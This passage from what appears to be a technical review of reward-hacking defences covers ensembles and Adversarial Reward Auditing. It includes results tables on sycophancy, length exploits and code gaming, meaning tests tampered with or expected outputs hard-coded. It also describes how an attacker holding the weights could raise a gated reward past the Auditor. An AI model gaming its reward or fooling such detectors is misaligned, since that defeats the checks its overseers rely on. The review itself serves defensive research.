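According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier studies, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and *Helping or Herding?* (2023), show that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. The main reason is that models trained on similar data share errors. If every member overrates confident answers, their scores agree and the penalty for disagreement is small.

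Penalising disagreement can also add noise. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had a correlation with the gold score of −0.70 on adversarial text and −0.05 on ordinary text. Squaring these figures shows that disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in that score on adversarial text and almost none on ordinary text. A penalty would therefore help little early in training, when most responses are ordinary, and become useful only after the policy had drifted.

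The correlation of −0.70 may overstate how useful the penalty would be. The attacker had trained to make the two models disagree, which widens the range of disagreement and tends to strengthen a correlation. The paper also uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted gap that its attacker maximises, so the figure may not apply to the quantity that an ensemble penalises.

An ensemble whose weights are all public gives little protection from an attacker, who can treat it as a single reward model and search for text that raises the combined score. Keeping one member private might help, since attacks have transferred poorly between some reward models. At Bukharin and colleagues' figure of 32 A100 hours per reward model, an ensemble of five would take 160 A100 hours to train, and each response would need five scores instead of one.

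### A detector that reads the reward model's internal state

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), by Beigi and colleagues, adds a detector called the Auditor instead of more reward models. The Auditor is a small network that uses the same kind of internal state as HARVE to estimate the probability that a response is genuine. It learns from preferred responses in the original dataset and suspicious responses generated by the Hacker, a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

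Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, ARA selects the suspicious ones with the score

$$S=(1-C)\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{r_{\text{hacker}}-r_{\text{preferred}}}{|r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}|}\right)$$

$C$ measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred one does. If the preferred response scores 5, the rejected one 3 and the Hacker's 8, the fraction is 1.5. When $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.15, but when $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.2 and the response is a likely exploit.

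The Hacker earns the reward model's score plus a bonus for fooling the Auditor, and the two train together. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones had an average $A$ of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a typical genuine response keeps about 79% of its reward and a typical exploit about 4%.

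This formula works only for positive rewards. If a suspected exploit has a reward of −4 and an $A$ of 0.1, the gate raises its reward to −0.04, above that of a genuine response with the same original score. The rewards in the paper appear to lie between 0 and 1, but many open reward models give negative scores, which a developer would have to rescale before applying the gate.

The table shows results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected outputs, and the last column is the share of programs that pass held-out tests.

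| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

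The ensemble undid about half of the increase in sycophancy and a third of the increase in code gaming, which fits the earlier finding that ensembles only slow reward hacking. ARA did better on every measure. It also beat a reward model retrained on the same Hacker's responses, so the detector helped beyond the effect of the extra data. The policy trained with ARA still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model.

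The paper's figures for the detector's accuracy are hard to reconcile. A random genuine response had an 82% chance of getting a higher $A$ than a random exploit, both on sycophancy and on average over the three tasks. Yet on sycophancy, for example, the reported error rates for the two classes are only 6.8% and 8.6%, which would make that chance at least $0.932\times0.914$, or 85%. The figures must come from different sets of responses, and the error rates probably describe an easier set.

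In one test, the genuine responses came from the same preference data as the Auditor's positive examples, while the exploits came from a policy. The Auditor might therefore be partly distinguishing responses by their source. Source can't be its only cue, because it would then suppress nearly all of a policy's reward, and ARA's policies did become more helpful.

Of these defences, ARA comes closest to being tested against an adaptive attack. The Hacker was trained to evade the Auditor throughout their joint training, and the final policy could also have earned more reward by fooling the Auditor. But the researchers did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor. They argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because ordinary policy training applies milder pressure, which doesn't address a deliberate attacker.

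Someone with both sets of weights could search directly for text that raises the gated reward. The KL penalty kept the Hacker's output close to normal language, so the Auditor's training data probably contained little gibberish. If the Auditor gave TOMPA's gibberish an $A$ of 0.6, the gated reward would be 36% of its average score of +43.8 on a Skywork model, or 15.8. A GPT-5 answer with a score of +17.5 and an $A$ of 0.89 would get a lower gated reward of 13.9.

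Detection also transfers unevenly between kinds of exploit. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length exploits detected the other kind fairly well, but transfer to or from code gaming was only slightly better than chance. An Auditor trained on known exploits might therefore miss a new kind.

### Tests, attackers and costs

None of the tests in the table involves a new deliberate search, such as TOMPA, against the finished defence.

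| Defence | What researchers tested | Strongest attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase regularisation | Edited pairs, best-of-64 | Fixed edits | One paraphrase per training response; 1.7 to 5.7 points of ordinary accuracy |
| Sum-to-zero regularisation | Unseen inputs, RLHF | A policy in training | One extra term in the loss |
| RRM | A planted phrase, best-of-64, DPO, RLHF | A policy in training | 3.4 times as much training data; 4 points of reasoning accuracy in one study |
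| CROME | Edited pairs, best-of-32 | Fixed edits | A language model to write the new pairs |
| HARVE | Faulty legal and general answers | Fixed faulty answers | About 235 labelled pairs; no training |
| Ensembles | Sycophancy, length and code gaming in RLHF | A policy in training | Training and running several reward models |
| ARA | Sycophancy, length and code gaming in RLHF | A Hacker trained alongside the detector | About 576 GPU hours on A40s |
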